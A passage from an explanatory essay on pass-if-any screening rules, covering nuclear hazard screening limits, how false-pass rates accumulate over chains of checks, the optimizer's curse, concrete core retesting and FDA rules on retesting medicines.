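- It is no more severe than another hazard that the plant's design already covers.
- Even at its greatest credible intensity, it cannot damage any equipment needed for a safe shutdown.

If none of them holds, she can estimate the risk with pessimistic assumptions and drop the hazard if its CDF is below 10⁻⁶ a year, or if its frequency is below 10⁻⁵ a year and its CCDP is below 0.1. Any hazard that meets the second test also meets the first, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶. EPRI advises a stricter limit for hazards with a *cliff edge*, where a slightly stronger event has much worse consequences, as when water first rises above a flood wall.

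In *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (2026), Fiely, Gaussa and other engineers at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse infer that the limit of 10⁻⁶ is 1 per cent of a total CDF of 10⁻⁴. That total is the highest at which the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accepts voluntary changes that an operator justifies with a risk assessment.

American analysts also follow a standard that ASME publishes with the American Nuclear Society (ANS). A survey by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), reports that the standard's 2013 edition has similar numerical tests and that analysts may also drop a hazard if it meets the criteria in the NRC's Standard Review Plan. NRC staff use that plan to review licence applications.

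The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) rejects this further ground, noting that a hazard may satisfy the review plan and still have a CDF too high for the numerical tests. The checks are then not nested, and a pass-if-any rule drops the hazard because it passes the most lenient one.

The ASME/ANS frequency test has another gap because it applies to the design-basis event, the flood or storm engineers assumed when they designed the plant. The design-basis flood may be extremely rare, while a smaller, more common flood contributes more to the CDF. Drouin and colleagues therefore require the analyst to check smaller events as well. If the CDF from the 100-year flood alone exceeds the limit, the analyst cannot drop external flooding, however rare the design-basis flood is.

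The calculation can itself be a fallback chain. Drouin and colleagues describe a progression from a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome, through a conservative analysis to a realistic but limited one. For fires in one room, the bounding analysis might assume that no fire is put out and that each one destroys all the equipment there. If the resulting CDF is below the limit, the analyst can stop. Otherwise she replaces some of the pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones and tries again. The steps are nested as long as each one overstates the risk at least as much as the next. Combining a pessimistic frequency with an optimistic estimate of the damage, which Drouin and colleagues warn against, can break this nesting because the two errors may partly cancel.

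### Conditions in the French method

The French method from IRSN also lets analysts drop a hazard that meets only one criterion, but Georgescu and colleagues attach conditions that make a false pass less likely.

| Criterion | Ground for dropping the hazard |
|---|---|
| Applicability | It cannot occur at the site, or close enough to affect it |
| Inclusion | Another hazard or accident in the risk study already covers it |
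| Dynamic | It is slow enough for protective measures to make the risk negligible |
| Risk | Its frequency of fuel damage is below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, and that of large, lasting releases is below 10⁻⁸ |

An analyst who drops a hazard under "inclusion" must add its frequency to that of the event that covers it. Suppose equipment faults cut off outside power at a rate of 10⁻² a year, and ice storms do the same at 2 × 10⁻³ a year. She can leave out a separate model of ice storms, but she has to raise the frequency of power loss to 1.2 × 10⁻² a year. Otherwise the study would omit the risk from ice storms. She must also check that an ice storm has no additional effects, such as a longer outage that exhausts the plant's fuel reserves or a simultaneous loss of power at neighbouring reactors. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that recent American licence applications do not rely on inclusion as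 the only ground for dropping a hazard.

Warning time alone does not satisfy the "dynamic" criterion. A river flood may take days to arrive, but the warning is of little use if the water rises higher than the dyke. Georgescu and colleagues therefore exclude from this criterion any hazard stronger than the protection was designed for, and they ask how reliable the barriers, alarms and staff would be. In December 1999, a severe storm drove waves over the dyke around the French plant at Blayais and flooded part of the site. The event raised questions about the design level and the warning systems.

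The "risk" criterion has two limits because a low frequency of fuel damage does not guarantee a low frequency of large releases, especially for spent fuel pools without a containment building. Georgescu and colleagues also say that a very low frequency is generally not enough if it is very uncertain. If an estimate of 10⁻⁹ could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the true value might be 10⁻⁶, ten times the fuel damage limit.

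The Belgian analysts Golovchuk and Van Opstal dropped fog, humidity, low groundwater and some other hazards because these cannot start an accident. Georgescu and colleagues do not accept this reason by itself, because a hazard that starts nothing can still disable a safety system that the plant needs when something else goes wrong. The Belgian criterion covers part of this concern, since analysts applying it must also check whether the hazard would disable the safety systems that a plant needs during a shutdown.

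### Small risks add up

A pass-if-any rule does not limit the total risk of the hazards that pass it. Even if all the premises of the argument for pressure vessels hold, they show only that each hazard is negligible by itself. If an analyst screened out 60 hazards with a CDF of 9 × 10⁻⁷ each, their total would be 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, more than half of the 10⁻⁴ on which Fiely and colleagues think the limit is based.

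That case is extreme, because most dropped hazards contribute almost nothing. Permafrost and sandstorms add no measurable risk in Belgium, so the total depends on the few hazards that come close to the limit. Golovchuk and Van Opstal obtained CDFs around their limit of 10⁻⁷ for lightning and solar storms, and dropped both because they treat the limit as an order of magnitude rather than an exact cutoff. Two hazards at 10⁻⁷ have a combined CDF of twice the limit. The result for solar storms would also be ten times higher without the judgement that only one extreme storm in ten would severely affect the Belgian plants.

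Accumulation becomes more important as reactors become safer. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a CDF of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ from internal events, which are mainly equipment failures and human errors. With a limit of 10⁻⁶, an analyst could drop an external hazard more dangerous than all of these combined. For this reason, NRC staff tell applicants not to use the standard's screening criteria for new light-water reactors, in staff positions that Sandia National Laboratories hosts online. The NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, a regulatory guide from 2020, says only that the limit "may need to be adjusted" for designs with a CDF below 10⁻⁶. Fiely and colleagues use a limit of 10⁻⁸, or 1 per cent of a CDF of 10⁻⁶.

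They test this limit on solar flares, which can induce currents in transmission lines and cut off a plant's outside power. Weak flares have a negligible effect. Storms stronger than that of March 1989 occur at a rate of about 1.96 × 10⁻² a year, and the authors put the CCDP at about 10⁻⁶ or less. For flares larger than any in 400 years of records, they count half an event, a statistical convention for events that no one has yet observed, and obtain 0.5/400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year. With a CCDP of 10⁻⁶ for both, the contributions are:

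1.96 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.125 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁸

This is about twice the limit, and the moderate flares exceed it on their own. If the CCDP were 5 × 10⁻⁷, both groups would fall below the limit, with the moderate flares at 9.8 × 10⁻⁹ and the largest ones at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An analyst who screened the groups separately would then drop solar flares, even though their total of 1.04 × 10⁻⁸ would still exceed the limit.

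Splitting has a larger effect on meteorites. Fiely and colleagues divide them into 17 size classes and estimate how often each class strikes the Earth. They use an impact simulator to find the distance at which the blast produces winds of 100 miles per hour, which they assume would damage a plant. The chance that a random impact affects a particular site is the area within that distance divided by the Earth's surface area of 510 million km². Objects 100 to 200 metres across strike the Earth 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, and their damage radius of 50 km gives an area of about 7,850 km². The frequency of damage at a particular site is therefore 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ × 7,850 / 510,000,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The table shows this class and some of the others.

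| Diameter | Impacts on Earth per year | Radius of damage | Frequency at the plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 1,500 m | 7.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,350 km | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100–200 m | 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 50 km | 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50–75 m | 1.30 × 10⁻³ | 22 km | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 25–50 m | 8.73 × 10⁻³ | 24 km | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3–10 m | 1.50 | 1 km | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| all 17 classes | | | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total here is the sum of the printed rows, although the paper's text gives 6.15 × 10⁻⁸. Only the class from 25 to 50 metres exceeds 10⁻⁸ by itself. An analyst who applied the limit to each class would drop the other 16, which add up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. She could then drop the remaining class by dividing it into four parts of equal frequency, at about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ each. The whole meteorite hazard would pass, although the risk had not changed. Fiely and colleagues avoid this by comparing the total with the limit, and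 conclude that meteorites need further analysis.

An analyst can also underestimate a hazard by calculating only part of it. Golovchuk and Van Opstal based their meteorite calculation on objects about 100 metres across, roughly the size that leaves a crater. They reasoned that smaller objects do limited damage, and cited the meteor about 20 metres across that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, which did little more than break windows and bring down the roof of an old factory. In Fiely and colleagues' table, however, objects smaller than 100 metres account for about 70 per cent of the total. That share may be too high, because Fiely and colleagues think newer plants can probably withstand winds above 100 miles per hour.

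Drouin and colleagues deal with splitting by limiting the total as well as the parts. An analyst may drop an accident sequence (a chain of events that leads to core damage) if it contributes less than 1 per cent of the CDF for its hazard, but all the sequences she drops must together contribute less than 5 per cent. If ten sequences contribute 0.8 per cent each, every one passes the first test, but their total of 8 per cent fails the second. She then has to lower the individual limit, because the cumulative limit takes precedence. Dividing a sequence into smaller ones therefore does not increase the total risk she may leave out.

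The budget works only for hazards with an estimated CDF. An analyst usually has no such estimate for a hazard she drops because it develops slowly or because another hazard is worse. She would need at least a rough upper estimate for each of these hazards to know how much risk she has dropped.

### Whether such small risks are worth calculating

Fiely and colleagues argue that the lower limit creates a lot of work and little insight. A meteorite is as likely to hit an old plant as a new one, but only the new plant's owner has to analyse the risk in detail, because the new plant is otherwise safer. The AP1000's total CDF is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, of which 41 per cent is an allowance for earthquakes and 32 per cent comes from fire. The entire meteorite estimate is about 3 per cent of that total. Westinghouse would benefit from a less demanding rule, but these proportions support its engineers' argument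 that refining the estimate would not change the main safety priorities.

They propose three possible changes:

- Set the limit at about 1 per cent of the CDF from all hazards instead of internal events alone, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the AP1000.
- Stop refining the frequency of events that would destroy the plant whatever its design, since the same events would probably devastate the surrounding area too.
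- Drop the magnitudes of a hazard that would devastate a continent or the whole world, such as meteorites over 1.5 km across.

The first change would barely affect the authors' own examples. The meteorite total would still be more than three times the limit, and solar flares would be almost exactly at it. Dropping the largest meteorites would lower the table's total only to 5.8 × 10⁻⁸. But the authors acknowledge that the table may greatly understate the frequency of the largest meteorites, because it counts only impacts within 1,350 km of the plant. If a strike anywhere on Earth would be a global catastrophe, the relevant frequency is 7.07 × 10⁻⁷, about 35 times the proposed limit.

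The argument that a reactor accident would hardly matter after such an event is convincing for an object over 1.5 km across, but much weaker for one 5 metres across. Under the paper's assumptions, the smaller object does no damage beyond 1 km. It could wreck the plant and leave the nearest town intact, so the release of radioactive material would be the main danger to the people living there.

The Nuclear Energy Agency mentions a related argument that analysts could leave out events with frequencies of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, because risk studies for nuclear plants already leave out wars and pandemics, which recur every few decades or centuries. The same comparison could equally be a reason to include wars and pandemics.

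An analyst can avoid the extra work without dropping the hazard. Drouin and colleagues allow her to keep a rough, conservative estimate in the assessment if it makes no significant difference to the decision. She could add 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ for meteorites to the AP1000's total without refining it further. But conservative estimates exaggerate some risks and can mask more important ones, so she should not use them to rank what needs improvement.

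### Limits with few reasons behind them

The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey found that screening limits differ widely between countries and organisations.

| Source of the limit | Drop the hazard if |
|---|---|
| ASME/ANS standard, United States | CDF is below 10⁻⁶ a year |
| NUREG/CR-5042, an older NRC report | CDF is below 10⁻⁷ a year |
| ASAMPSA_E, a European research project | Fuel damage frequency is below 10⁻⁷ a year, or below 1 per cent of the plant's total if that is lower |
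| Canadian standard N290.17 | Large release frequency is below 10⁻⁷ a year |
| Swiss regulator | CDF or fuel damage frequency is below 10⁻⁹ a year |

The Canadian limit is not directly comparable with the others, because only some core damage accidents lead to a large release. The American and Swiss limits for core damage differ by a factor of 1,000. An analyst could drop a hazard with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁸ under the American standard but would have to keep it under the Swiss limit. The survey found that many documents do not explain the basis for their limits. For example, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency sets a 10 per cent limit for correlated hazards without giving a technical basis.

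The survey also found that analysts rarely consider uncertainty when they screen hazards. Many documents do not specify whether a limit applies to the mean, the median or an upper bound, and this choice can decide whether a hazard passes. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a hazard's CDF lies between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, a thousandfold range like the one the agency cites for the frequency of small coolant leaks (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ a year). If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve common in risk studies, the median is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the mean about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The hazard would then pass a limit of 10⁻⁶ if the limit applied to the median, but not if it applied to the mean.

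For some hazards whose records are too short, the agency suggests that analysts build physical maximums into their statistical models. One example is the greatest rainfall that the moisture in the air allows. But the agency found little published work on how to establish these maximums.

### Hazards that matter only together

The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan to a combination of external hazards that far exceeded what the owner and the regulator had expected. Screening hazards one at a time can miss such combinations. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of an earthquake on a hot day. The plant can cope with the heat as long as its extra air conditioning works, but an earthquake may break it. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to break the air conditioning occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁴ a year, and the plant needs the air conditioning on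 10 days a year. The two then coincide at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10/365 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year. This is 27 times IRSN's limit for fuel damage, so the analyst cannot drop the combination on frequency alone.

Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, propose a screening method for Japanese plants that accounts for combined hazards. The method normally drops a hazard that meets at least one of five criteria, but it keeps some hazards that could be dropped if considered alone. For example, a chemical release from a road accident near the site may be harmless by itself, but after another hazard has damaged the plant, it could keep staff from reaching the equipment they need to operate.

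The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of hazards. In Choi and colleagues' study, the 25 hazards left after the first screening form 300 possible pairs. They sort the hazards into 16 groups, which reduces this to 120 pairs of groups. They then propose screening combinations by frequency, conservatively assuming that any occurrence could lead directly to core damage. Only the remaining combinations need a closer look at how the hazards would damage equipment and how the plant would respond. The order of events also matters, because one hazard can weaken a structure before another arrives.

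The Japanese method requires analysts to recognise at the start which individually harmless hazards might matter in combination. The IRSN method depends less on such foresight, because Georgescu and colleagues remove only geographically impossible hazards before they form combinations, and then apply the same four criteria to each combination that can occur. An analyst can therefore drop a hazard as slow or rare and still consider it later as part of a combination. Choi and colleagues say analysts may have to reassess earlier decisions in light of later results, but they leave the procedure to future work.

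## How a pass-if-any rule changes the error rates

Just as risks add up over the hazards that a nuclear analyst leaves out, errors add up over the checks that an engineer applies to one component. If the engineer knows how often each check errs and how often their errors coincide, she can calculate how many false fails an extra check corrects and how many false passes it adds.

### Bounds on the error rates

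Let p₁ be the false-pass rate of check 1, meaning the probability that an unsafe component passes it, and let p₂, p₃ and so on be the rates of the other checks. P is the false-pass rate of the whole gate. Every unsafe component that passes the laxest check gets through the gate, so P cannot be lower than that check's rate. Nor can P be higher than the sum of all the rates, because the sum includes every unsafe component that passes at least one check, and counts some of them more than once:

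max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≤ P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The bounds hold however the errors are related. If the checks err independently, so that the result of one check on an unsafe component gives no information about the others, P has an exact value:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Adding checks to the chain makes false fails rarer, because the gate rejects a safe component only if every check fails it. The gate's false-fail rate is therefore at most the lowest false-fail rate among the checks. If the checks' errors are independent, it is the product of their false-fail rates.

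### A thousand components

In an invented example, 1,000 components go through a chain of three checks, and 20 of them are unsafe.

| | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| False-fail rate | 30% | 20% | 5% |

The gate's false-pass rate must lie between 10 and 13 per cent. If the checks err independently, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 12.7 per cent. Without check 3 it would be 3.0 per cent, but check 3 also reduces the false-fail rate from 6 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

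The next table follows the components through the chain. The figures are averages over many such groups, so they are not whole numbers.

| | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe components tested | 980 | 294 | 58.8 |
| Unsafe components tested | 20 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| Unsafe share of those tested | 2% | 6.3% | 24.8% |
| Safe components accepted | 686 | 235.2 | 55.9 |
| Unsafe components accepted | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
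| Unsafe share of those accepted | 0.03% | 0.17% | 3.4% |

Check 3 lets through about three-quarters of the 2.5 unsafe components that the gate accepts. It also passes 55.9 safe components that the gate would otherwise reject, or about 29 for each unsafe one it lets through, compared with about 594 for check 2. Keeping check 3 is therefore justified only if one false pass does less harm than about 29 false fails. That may be true for a garden fence, but it is unlikely for a pressure vessel beside a control room.

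The laxest check, check 3, is also the best one to improve. Halving its false-pass rate would lower the gate's rate to 7.8 per cent, while eliminating every false pass at check 1 would lower it only to 11.8 per cent.

### Who reaches the last check

About a quarter of the components that reach check 3 are unsafe, against 2 per cent at the start. The first two checks accept most of the safe components and very few of the unsafe ones, so the unsafe ones make up a growing share of what is left. Each fail changes the odds that a component is unsafe:

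odds after a fail = odds before × (1 − p)/f

The odds start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A fail on check 1 multiplies them by 0.99/0.30 = 3.3, and a fail on check 2 multiplies them by 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. Together, the two fails multiply the odds by about 16, to roughly 1 to 3.

About 3.4 per cent of the components accepted only at check 3 are unsafe, compared with 0.03 per cent of those accepted at check 1, a ratio of about 115. Check 3's leniency explains only part of this difference. If check 3 had the same false-pass rate (1 per cent) and false-fail rate (30 per cent) as check 1, 0.47 per cent of the components it accepted would still be unsafe, about 16 times the share at check 1.

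The order of the checks doesn't change the gate's overall error rates, but it does affect how far the engineer can trust a pass from a given check. If she ran check 3 first, it would accept 931 safe components and 2 unsafe ones, so only 0.2 per cent of its acceptances would be false. She can't use that figure to judge a pass from check 3 after two fails, although a laboratory that tried out the check on ordinary components would get a similar figure and might reasonably think the check was good.

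### When the checks err together

All of these results except the bounds assume independence, which real checks seldom have. For two checks, the correlation between their false passes, written ρ, changes the gate's rate as follows:

P = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

For checks 1 and 2, the gate's false-pass rate P is 2.98 per cent minus 1.39 percentage points times the correlation ρ. Given the two checks' false-pass rates, ρ cannot exceed about 0.70. At that value, every unsafe component that passes check 1 also passes check 2, and P is 2 per cent. A negative correlation can raise P to at most 3 per cent. When false passes are rare, independence is therefore close to the worst case for P.

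A stronger assumption is that all three checks are nested, which gives the gate the same error rates as check 3. At the other extreme, no unsafe component passes more than one check, and no safe component fails both check 1 and check 2.

| | Nested checks | Independent errors | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate of the gate | 10% | 12.7% | 13% |
| False-fail rate of the gate | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
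| Unsafe share of those reaching check 3 | 9.1% | 24.8% | 100% |
| Unsafe share of those accepted at check 3 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 100% |

The gate's false-pass rate changes little between columns, because check 3 accounts for most of it in each, but its false-fail rate changes much more. An engineer who assumes the checks are independent when they are nested would expect the gate to reject about 3 safe components, but it would reject 49. Nesting also lowers the unsafe share of the components accepted at check 3, from 115 times the share at check 1 to about 37 times.

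In the last column, the first two checks have already accepted every safe component, so check 3 can only add unsafe ones. This is an extreme case, but it shows why an engineer should be careful about adding a lenient check after two good ones that rarely fail the same safe component.

Errors can be correlated even when the checks have nothing in common, because some unsafe components are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 5 of the 20 unsafe components are only slightly too weak, and the other 15 are so weak that they never pass any check. Suppose also that each of the 5 has a 4 per cent chance of passing check 1, an 8 per cent chance of passing check 2 and a 40 per cent chance of passing check 3. The average pass rates over all 20 are again 1, 2 and 10 per cent. The gate has a 1 − 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.60 = 47 per cent chance of accepting each of the 5, so the overall false-pass rate is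 11.8 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent if the errors were independent.

The calculations also treat the error rates of the individual checks as fixed. If an ultrasonic gauge overstates the thickness of every wall, all three checks become more lenient at once and the bounds rise. An engineer can avoid assumptions about overlap by measuring how often check 3 passes components that she knows are unsafe and that have already failed checks 1 and 2.

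### Why the two rules need different error levels

Statisticians usually design a test to stay within a maximum error rate chosen in advance, called the *level* of the test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) applies this to a buyer who inspects a product with several requirements. Its example is upholstery fabric, which is acceptable only if it meets all nine requirements of an American standard, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, a tear strength of 6 pounds and a flammability test.

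Berger's method tests each requirement separately at the same level, say 5 per cent, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The buyer's risk of accepting bad fabric is then also at most 5 per cent. Bad fabric misses at least one requirement, for example tear strength. It passes the tear test at most 5 per cent of the time, and the other eight tests cannot make acceptance more likely. The argument does not require the tests to be independent, which is useful because Berger thought it would be very hard to model how all nine measurements vary together.

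The risk comes closest to 5 per cent when the fabric just misses one requirement and easily meets all the others. The buyer therefore could not relax the individual tests without exceeding her limit. Berger also shows that, under further conditions, no other test from a reasonable class rejects less good fabric while keeping the same limit on the risk of accepting bad fabric. He suspected that such a simple method was not new, but he found no description of it in the quality control literature. His account later appeared in a 1982 journal article with the same title.

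Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Hypothesis Testing*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, also uses the fabric example. The hypothesis that the fabric is bad is a union of possibilities, such as too weak or too flammable, and the buyer rules it out only in the intersection, where the fabric passes every test.

A pass-if-any rule has no such protection, because any one of the checks can let an unsafe component through and their false-pass rates accumulate. Three independent checks at 5 per cent each give the gate a false-pass rate of 14.3 per cent, and ten give it 40.1 per cent. The *Hypothesis Testing* notes show the same structure in the two-sided t test, in which a researcher reports a difference if an average is much too high or much too low. To keep the total error rate at 5 per cent, she normally allows 2.5 per cent on each side.

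The simplest correction, which statisticians call the Bonferroni method, is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If a gate has three checks and a limit of 5 per cent, an equal split gives each check 1.67 per cent, but the shares can differ. The method works however the checks are correlated, because it relies only on the upper bound. In the thousand-component example, checks 1 and 2 already use 3 per cent, so an engineer with a limit of 5 per cent would have to reduce check 3 from 10 per cent to 2 per cent or drop it.

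Stricter checks each reject more safe components, but the gate as a whole may still reject fewer. Suppose that each check measures strength with a random, normally distributed error. For a level of 5 per cent, the reading must exceed the safety limit by 1.64 standard deviations of that error, and for 1.67 per cent, by 2.13. A safe component whose true strength is 3 standard deviations above the limit fails the ordinary check 8.8 per cent of the time and the stricter one 19.2 per cent of the time, but it fails all three of a set of independent strict checks only 0.7 per cent of the time. This is a good argument for a pass-if-any rule with corrected levels, provided the checks are independent. If the three checks always make the same error, the gate rejects the component 19.2 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the single ordinary check.

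### The best of several estimates

Many engineering checks estimate a single quantity, such as the pressure at which a vessel would burst. If several estimates are held to the same requirement, accepting the vessel when any of them meets it means accepting it when the highest one does. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even if each is right on average.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. They consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best. If the options have equal true values and the estimates have independent normal errors, the higher of two estimates exceeds the true value by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The average excess is 0.85 standard deviations for three estimates, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019)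 reproduces the paper's main examples.

These figures can be applied to a vessel that must withstand 1,200 psi but would burst at 1,150 psi. Each estimate of its burst pressure is right on average, with a standard deviation of 50 psi.

| Independent estimates | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 psi | 16% |
| 2 | 1,178 psi | 29% |
| 3 | 1,192 psi | 40% |
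| 4 | 1,201 psi | 50% |
| 10 | 1,227 psi | 82% |

With four estimates, the highest is above the requirement on average, even though the vessel is 50 psi too weak and no method is biased. A pipeline operator who takes the higher of the two B31G predictions gets the same effect on a smaller scale.

The bias is smaller when the options differ in value, because the highest estimate then tends to belong to the best option. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the average disappointment from the 0.22 standard deviations first printed to 0.54. The original figures for options of equal value were right. Smith and Winkler call equal values the worst possible case. That case may be unusual for someone choosing between investments, but it is normal in pass-if-any screening, where all the estimates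 are about the same vessel.

Correlation between the estimates reduces the bias. In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, two estimates of equally good options are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the estimates are independent, at least one is too high 75 per cent of the time. If they always err in the same direction, both are too high half the time and both too low half the time, so picking the higher one adds no bias. Two burst calculations based on the same thickness scan are likely to fall between these two cases.

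Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst decides beforehand what values are plausible and then moves each estimate towards them by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst may not know where to get the necessary probabilities. For a single vessel, though, much of the benefit comes from taking the failing results into account. If three equally reliable methods give 1,140, 1,170 and 1,210 psi, a fallback chain accepts the vessel because the last result is above 1,200 psi. The average is only 1,173 psi, and a Bayesian analyst would not get an answer above 1,200 psi either, unless she had good reason to expect a strong vessel.

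Another remedy is to use separate data for choosing and for estimating, as in cross-fitting. *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper that compares several corrections, finds that cross-fitting performs best when the options are similar. An engineer could pick the most favorable calculation with one thickness scan and repeat it with a second. This removes the advantage the calculation got from lucky readings in the first scan, but it doesn't correct a formula that is too optimistic for the kind of damage being assessed.

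### Repeating the same check

An engineer who repeats one check until the component passes is using a fallback chain of identical checks. If check 3 has a false-pass rate of 10 per cent and its errors are random, an unsafe component has a 19 per cent chance of passing at least once in two attempts, 27 per cent in three and 65 per cent in ten. With no limit on attempts, it is practically certain to pass, after ten attempts on average, and even check 1 would eventually accept every component.

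Only random errors accumulate in this way. If a calculation passes a tall column because it neglects the wind, it will pass the column every time, so repeating it does not change the false-pass rate. A systematic false fail also recurs every time, so repeating a check helps safe components only when they failed it partly by chance.

Concrete that meets the standards can still fail a strength test by chance. Builders fill cylindrical moulds with concrete from a delivery and crush the hardened cylinders after 28 days. *Expect Compressive Strength Test Results Less Than Specified Strength on Every Project* (Klinger, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) explains that producers choose their mixtures so that about 10 per cent of individual tests fall below the specified strength. It estimates that a mixture strong enough to avoid such results altogether would cost up to $15 more per cubic yard. The acceptance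 rules allow for some low results, but about 1 in 100 tests still fail those rules when the mixture meets the standards, according to NRMCA (2021), the trade association for ready-mixed concrete. A project with 100,000 cubic yards of concrete needs at least 667 tests, so its builder should expect about seven failures even if none of the concrete is bad.

ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code for structural concrete, therefore provides a second check. If a cylinder test is too low, further inquiry confirms that the concrete is probably weak, and calculations show that the structure may be significantly less safe, the engineer may have three cores drilled from the structure. Under the 2019 edition, as ACI's *Low-strength cylinder test results* confirms, the concrete is structurally adequate if both of these conditions hold:

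- The three cores average at least 85 per cent of the specified strength.
- No single core is below 75 per cent of it.

For concrete specified at 4,000 psi, a single cylinder test may be as low as 3,500 psi. The cores must average at least 3,400 psi, and none may be below 3,000 psi. A core's size, shape and moisture all affect its measured strength, so the lower limits for cores do not by themselves make the second check more lenient.

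Cores give concrete that has failed the cylinder test another way to pass, but the engineer must average the three cores and cannot pick the best one. This makes weak concrete much less likely to pass. Suppose, in another invented case, that the concrete in a wall has 80 per cent of the specified strength, and that individual cores vary around this with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If only one of the three cores had to reach 85 per cent, the wall would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The average of the three reaches 85 per cent only about 14 per cent of the time, and the minimum for single cores lowers the chance of passing a little further.

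Retesting is also easier to defend if test errors mostly lower the result. Klinger and colleagues argue that any mistake in making, storing or crushing a cylinder lowers its measured strength, so a faulty test gives a lower bound. If that is right, the highest of several results from the same concrete is often the closest to its true strength, and the optimizer's curse largely disappears. *Compressive Strength of Cores and Specification Compliance* (Concrete International, 2020) describes a case that supports them. A technician left cylinders in the cold for a week, and they broke at an average of 2,750 psi, less than half the specified 6,000 psi. Three cores from the same beams reached 4,940, 4,970 and 5,370 psi. The argument does not apply to the cores, however, because concrete varies within a structure and the strongest core may come from the strongest spot.

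Those cores averaged 84.8 per cent of the specified strength, and the engineer rejected the beams. Bruce Suprenant of the American Society of Concrete Contractors, answering for the magazine, thought they should pass. The code gives the limit as a whole number, so under ACI's rounding conventions anything above 84.5 per cent counts as 85. The 10 psi shortfall hardly matters for safety, but a rounding rule should be settled before anyone knows the result, because otherwise it becomes another way to pass.

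The code also permits additional cores where the results are erratic, and the clause sets no limit on how many. Concrete International refers to a statistical test for outliers, under which these three results were not erratic and had to stand. Without such a test, an engineer could call any low core erratic and drill another. If she replaces only low results, the average of the remaining cores will be too high. Interpreting core results also leaves a lot of room for judgement. ACI's *Guide for Obtaining Cores and Interpreting Compressive Strength Results* (2010) cites a survey in which 23 practitioners estimated the concrete's strength from the same ten core results, and their estimates ranged from 3,000 to 5,000 psi.

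In practice there can be more than two checks. Klinger and colleagues recommend engineering judgement first, then reserve cylinders, then tests on the structure such as a rebound hammer test, and cores only in extreme cases. NRMCA (2024) adds that a load test may be necessary if the cores are deficient too. Klinger and colleagues would let an engineer accept concrete on one reserve cylinder crushed at a later age, although a single cylinder is not a strength test under the code. This is reasonable if the full load also arrives later, because concrete gains strength with time, but it replaces an average of two or three cylinders with a single result.

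### Retesting medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is much stricter about repeated tests. Its inspectors found that some manufacturers tested a medicine until it passed and then disregarded the earlier failures without a scientific reason. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this "testing into compliance" and describes it as unscientific. Suppose a batch must contain at least 90 per cent of the labelled amount of a drug but actually contains 89 per cent, and the test has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Like the vessel that was 50 psi too weak, the batch passes a single test 16 per cent of the time but passes at least one of ten tests 82 per cent of the time.

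The guidance allows a manufacturer to retest part of the original sample, preferably with a second analyst, but the manufacturer must set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it in response to the results. If the laboratory finds a clear error in the first test, such as a faulty dilution, the retest result replaces the first result, though the original data stay on file. Otherwise, the manufacturer must report all the results, including the first, and consider them together.

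Averaging the results does not solve this problem. In one of the FDA's examples, a medicine must contain 90 to 110 per cent of the labelled amount. The first test gives 89 per cent, and two retests give 90 and 91 per cent. The average is 90 per cent, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 per cent have the same average, but the main conclusion from them is that the measurements may be unreliable.

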